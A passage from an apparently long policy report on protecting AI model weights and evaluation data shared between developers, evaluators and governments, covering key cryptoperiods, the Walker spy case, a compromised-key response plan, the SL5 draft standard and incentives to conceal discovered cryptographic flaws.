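No rival governments are publicly known to have tested a complete device of this kind. According to the flexible design's overview, published in April 2025, several technical problems remained and early versions might have to compromise on security. Some parts are further along. Nvidia's protected mode did not then support work spread across several GPUs, but Pour Demain has since audited a model in an enclave of eight GPUs. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication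 delays. Neither would satisfy a hostile government, because current enclaves fail against someone with physical access and Nvidia controls the design.

### The American and Chinese talks

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should always keep AI under human control, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement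 released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

No known public text from these talks covers encryption, keys or the exchange of model artefacts. The incident channel could work without shared hardware, because its messages would be short and each government could encrypt and decrypt them on machines it had built itself, using methods both had agreed on.

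Guardrails that each country had to verify would be much harder to put in place. If the two governments agreed to limit training computation, inspectors would need a device that both governments trusted, inside a data centre that one of them controlled. The governments could start with a device much simpler than an AI chip, such as a jointly built box that checks the hash of a weight file or compares one number with a limit, and try it on public models. Britain and Norway, which are allies, took about seven years to get from their first joint design work to a plutonium check that worked in the laboratory. AI might speed up the engineering, but the governments would still have to agree on who guards the box at night.

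## When should keys and systems be reviewed, and what can be done after a compromise?

Even a device that two parties built and inspected together needs rechecking, because staff leave, companies change hands and researchers find new attacks. An exchange needs four kinds of review, each on its own schedule. The intervals below would suit most exchanges.

| Review | Interval | How long a change takes |
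|---|---|---|
| Replace a key | From one file to two years | Minutes, or days if a courier carries it |
| Check the custody records | One month | Hours |
| Reassess an algorithm or device | One year | Often years |
| Renegotiate the agreement | Two years | Months |

Parties that reviewed everything at one annual meeting would check their custody records too rarely and reopen their contract too often. Replacing an algorithm takes longest. In June 2026 the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gave federal agencies four and a half years, until 31 December 2030, to remove as much quantum risk as feasible, although mathematicians have known since 1994 that a quantum computer could break RSA.

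### How long a key should last

NIST divides a symmetric key's cryptoperiod into two overlapping parts. The sender may encrypt with the key only during the first, but the recipient may decrypt until the end of the second. The table gives the periods Barker suggests in the December 2025 draft of NIST's guidance for the keys an AI exchange is most likely to use.

| Key | How long it may protect new material | How long it may still open or check old material |
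|---|---|---|
| Data key, file in transit | Up to two years, or about a day to a week for large volumes | Up to three more years |
| Data key, stored file | A limited amount of data, such as one file | Until the file no longer needs to be secret or available |
| Wrapping key, for sending keys | Up to two years, or about a day to a week if it wraps very many keys | Up to three more years |
| Wrapping key, for stored keys | A limited number of keys | Until nobody needs those keys |
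| Long-term KEM key pair | One to two years | Up to two years, sometimes longer |
| Single-use KEM key pair | One exchange | Until that exchange is finished |
| Signing key pair | One to three years | Several years |

These periods are rough guidelines, and they should be shorter when a key encrypts many files, when the key is more exposed, or when a leak would do more harm. A leaked key reveals every file encrypted under it. Exposure grows with the number of copies of the key, staff turnover and the weakness of the device that holds it. The harm depends partly on how long the files have to stay secret.

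Barker explains that whether to use a key for one year or two depends mainly on how likely somebody is to obtain the key in that time, and very little on the strength of the cipher.

If a developer and an evaluator exchange one file a week under the same wrapping key for two years, a thief who gets that key could open up to 104 files. Replacing the key every quarter would lower that maximum to about 13, and a fresh ML-KEM exchange for each file would lower it to one. The fresh exchange is automatic and adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason to keep a wrapping key for two years just because the guidance allows it.

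When people carry keys by hand, however, each trip is another chance to lose a package or skip a check. Barker warns that frequent, badly controlled deliveries can be riskier than a few careful ones.

### The Walker case

The US Navy changed the settings of its cipher machines daily, but the Soviet Union was still able to read many of its messages for years. The settings came on printed key lists, often covering a month, and a custodian could photograph a whole list before anyone had used it. Daily changes gave no protection against someone who already had a copy of the list.

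John Walker, the communications specialist whose photographs never showed up in an inventory, sold cryptographic material from at least 1967 until he retired from the Navy in 1976, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. His friend Jerry Whitworth, another Navy communications specialist, continued to supply it. The ring also included Walker's brother and son. In June 1985 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that the spying had gone on for 18 years and caused serious losses.

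The ciphers themselves were reasonably strong. Walker supplied key lists for the KL-7, according to Crypto Museum. American specialists had expected in 1953 that this machine, known as ADONIS, would stay secure for 20 years. According to a thesis abstract that Schneier quotes in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, Walker also compromised the system that carried all of the Navy's operational orders to ships at sea.

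The Soviet Union was buying the key lists. The armed services had reasonably assumed that an enemy could do nothing with a captured machine without them. A retired officer quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute said that about 30 KW-7 machines had been lost in Vietnam, and North Korea captured others with the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968. The Soviet Union didn't need to steal the messages, because ships send them by radio and anyone with a receiver can record them. An encrypted weight file sent over the internet may be nearly as easy to collect.

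Nobody in the Navy discovered the theft. Another article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that 20 years of military failures should have raised suspicions. It compares the case with that of the German navy, whose commander was assured that Enigma was safe after Britain had captured a complete machine. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) reports that Walker blamed the end of his spying on his former wife, Barbara, who had reported him to the FBI.

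Besides tightening the two-person rule, the US government later changed how it delivered keys. During the 1990s, the NSA's Electronic Key Management System began replacing paper keys with encrypted electronic ones, which staff load into equipment from a small device without reading them. Barker now recommends that no one should ever see a secret key in readable form, and that organisations record every access to one.

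Walker would have found much less to photograph, but an insider could still make the system wrap a key for an extra recipient. The monthly custody check should therefore count the keys and compare the list of recipients with the contract.

### A leaked wrapping key, day by day

Suppose a developer and an evaluator start using a shared wrapping key on day 1. On day 45 someone secretly copies the evaluator's backup of the key, and on day 80 a custodian notices that the seal on the backup is broken. By then the parties have exchanged five files.

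| File | Day sent | Route | Position on day 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of model A | 10 | Network | Exposed if anyone recorded the transfer |
| Secret test set | 30 | Network | Exposed if anyone recorded the transfer |
| Activation logs | 40 | Courier, on a drive now in a safe | Safe unless somebody copied the drive |
| Weights of model B | 60 | Network, with a second secret sent by courier | Safe while the second secret is safe |
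| Evaluation report | 75 | Network | Exposed if anyone recorded the transfer |

The thief took the wrapping key on day 45, but it also opens the files from days 10 and 30 because the thief can use it to recover each data key and decrypt any recording. Model B is safe because its data key was wrapped under a combination of the shared key and the courier's secret.

The response could go as follows.

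1. **First hour.** The custodian reports the broken seal without waiting for proof. Barker makes this the duty of anyone who suspects a compromise. The evaluator calls a named contact at the developer, on a channel that doesn't depend on the suspect key, and both sides stop wrapping anything with it.
2. **First day.** Both sides use their custody records to list every data key wrapped under the suspect key. They tell the owner of each file, including any government that contributed test questions, and ask the cloud host to preserve its access logs.
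3. **Days 2 and 3.** They generate a new wrapping key on equipment the intruder could not have reached. They then re-encrypt the stored files with new data keys and delete the old encrypted copies.
4. **First two weeks.** Investigators establish how the intruder got in. The evaluator writes new test questions, and the developer fixes the weaknesses described in the report.
5. **When nothing needs it.** Both sides destroy the old wrapping key and record who witnessed it.

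In step 3, wrapping the old data keys again under the new wrapping key would take milliseconds, but it would be useless against a thief who has already unwrapped them. Re-encrypting a 2-terabyte file with new data keys takes under an hour, so the time saved doesn't justify the shortcut.

If the only copy of a file is encrypted under the suspect key, Barker allows the owner to keep using that key to decrypt the file under controlled conditions, but not to encrypt anything new.

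None of this makes the weights of model A secret again, because the old key can always decrypt a recording of the transfer. Revoking the key doesn't remove copies that have already been decrypted either, so the developer can only ask the evaluator to delete them and shut down any enclave running them. The developer should assume that model A has been stolen and decide whether to warn the public or strengthen defences against what the model can do.

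A leaked signing key causes a different problem, because the thief can forge new results that look genuine. A report that an independent authority timestamped before the leak is still good evidence, but anything signed later needs checking another way.

Some losses don't involve a key. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a training method can leak through a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An evaluator who learned such a method while testing a model will still know it after every key has been replaced.

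### The SL5 draft standard

RAND's SL5 is the security level meant to stop attacks by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn it into specific requirements, with help from security staff at AI companies and former government officials. The task force behind the standard wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

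The draft, version 0.1, has several requirements that bear on keys:

- Two authorised people must approve sensitive operations on protected weights or the keys to them, and software should enforce this, for example by splitting the key.
- Each AI chip that handles the weights must store its keys in a secure part of the chip that the host computer cannot read.
- Links between buildings must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers.
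- The weights must stay in isolated "Weight Enclaves", whole sections of a data centre with a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

Limiting outgoing data is a clever way to protect weights. The draft doesn't specify a rate, but at 100 kilobits per second, a 2-terabyte file would take about five years to transfer out. A 256-bit key would take less than three milliseconds, so protected key storage is just as important.

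Facilities must follow parts of the US standard for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. That means continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio leakage, no wireless devices, and double doors that admit one person at a time. Companies must rescreen ordinary staff every 18 months and those with the most sensitive access every 13 months. They must also review job risk levels and access agreements every year, and keep assessing their suppliers.

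Much of this takes years to prepare, which is why Thiergart and colleagues chose these requirements for the first version. Developers have to plan buildings, and chip makers have to include the security features before they send a design to the factory. Current chips fall short of the requirements; NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, still relies on the main processor for some of its protection.

The draft is less useful for running an exchange day to day, because it sets no cryptoperiods and no procedure for a compromised key. It also lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities, which a distrustful partner shouldn't accept without an outside inspection. SL5 would also be awkward for evaluators. They couldn't freely write and run code next to the weights, because every program there has to be tested and signed first. Visitors without the highest clearance would also need a constant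 escort.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private background checks may not be enough against a state, and that even two encryption devices may not secure a long-distance link.

### What developers have promised

Companies' public security commitments are much weaker than SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* compares two company frameworks from 2025. Google DeepMind planned SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, although SL2 isn't meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI made no commitment to any concrete security measure, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

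When Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, and an evaluator or a government needs more than a general security level. Either should write the measures it relies on into the exchange agreement, along with cryptoperiods and deadlines for reporting a leak. Nevo proposes that the US government test strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them, sometimes starting with an insider's credentials. An evaluator holding valuable weights could hire a security company to run a similar test once a year.

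### Events that should trigger a review

Regular reviews will miss sudden changes, so the agreement should also list events that require action at once. The deadlines below are suggestions.

| Event | First action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A person with access to keys leaves or changes jobs | Remove the access and replace any key that person could have copied | Same day |
| The two sides' custody records disagree | Suspend the key and investigate | One day |
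| Researchers publish a flaw in approved hardware | Release no more keys to affected machines until someone has fixed and checked them | One day |
| Researchers publish a better attack on an approved algorithm | Meet and decide whether to switch to the backup | One week |
| A party or a key supplier is about to change owners | Pause new transfers until the other side agrees to continue | Before the sale |
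| The developer wants to share a much more capable model | Reassess who may hold it, and how many approvals a key needs | Before the transfer |

The last event is easy to overlook because nothing has gone wrong, but a new model may be worth far more effort to steal than the one the parties had in mind when they chose their safe and custodian. The parties could easily disagree about whether a model is "more capable", so the agreement could use a threshold that somebody else applies, such as the NSA's decision that a model is covered by the US testing framework.

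A review can end with no changes. After the lattice results of November 2026, for instance, two parties could reasonably have kept using ML-KEM for routine files. They should write down their reasons whether or not they change anything, so the next reviewers know what to check.

All these triggers depend on both sides learning what has happened. Someone who knows about a hidden flaw, or who secretly owns a company, as with Crypto AG, may not intend to tell anyone.

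### When one party finds the flaw first

After the encryption warnings of December 2026, some organisations knew much more than others. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but wouldn't name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. Matthew Prince, head of Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed but couldn't yet give all the details, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Most other users had only the public warning.

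There is a good case for keeping such details secret for a while, because publishing them would help attackers before people could upgrade. In its guidance, the NSA partly avoided this problem by telling operators of sensitive networks to remove several unapproved methods, without saying that anyone had broken them (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But a government planning to read other countries' files would also keep the details secret, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

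Parties to an AI exchange would face the same temptation. A government might stay quiet about a broken cipher so it can read a rival's test results. An evaluator might hide a break-in to avoid losing access to future models, and a developer might hide one to protect a product launch.

The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret for spying. A flaw kept secret can cause serious harm if others learn to exploit it. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting a Windows flaw, for more than five years before it was stolen. After the tool leaked in 2017, the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals, although Microsoft had already released a fix.

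As AI models improve, a party that finds a flaw should gain less by keeping quiet about it. If other organisations together have a 5% chance each month of finding the same flaw, the chance that at least one has found it within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If better models raise the monthly chance to 20%, the chance over a year rises to 93%. A party that uses the same algorithm for its own secrets would then take a serious risk by saying nothing, although it could still move its own files to another system before warning its partner.

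To reduce the incentive, an agreement should let either side demand a switch to the backup algorithm without giving a reason, much as Britain and the United States could each reject a cipher in 1946. Such a demand would hint that something was wrong, so the parties should also practise switching at random times to make a real emergency harder to recognise.

Each party should also have to disclose when it stops using a shared algorithm for its own comparable files. The agreement could require notice of a break-in within 24 hours and penalise hiding one much more heavily than suffering one. An evaluator that expects to lose its contract for reporting a break-in has a strong reason to hide it.

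Rival states would find these promises almost impossible to enforce, since neither could prove what the other's codebreakers knew. They would do better to assume the other side will stay silent and rely on a hybrid of methods chosen by each side.
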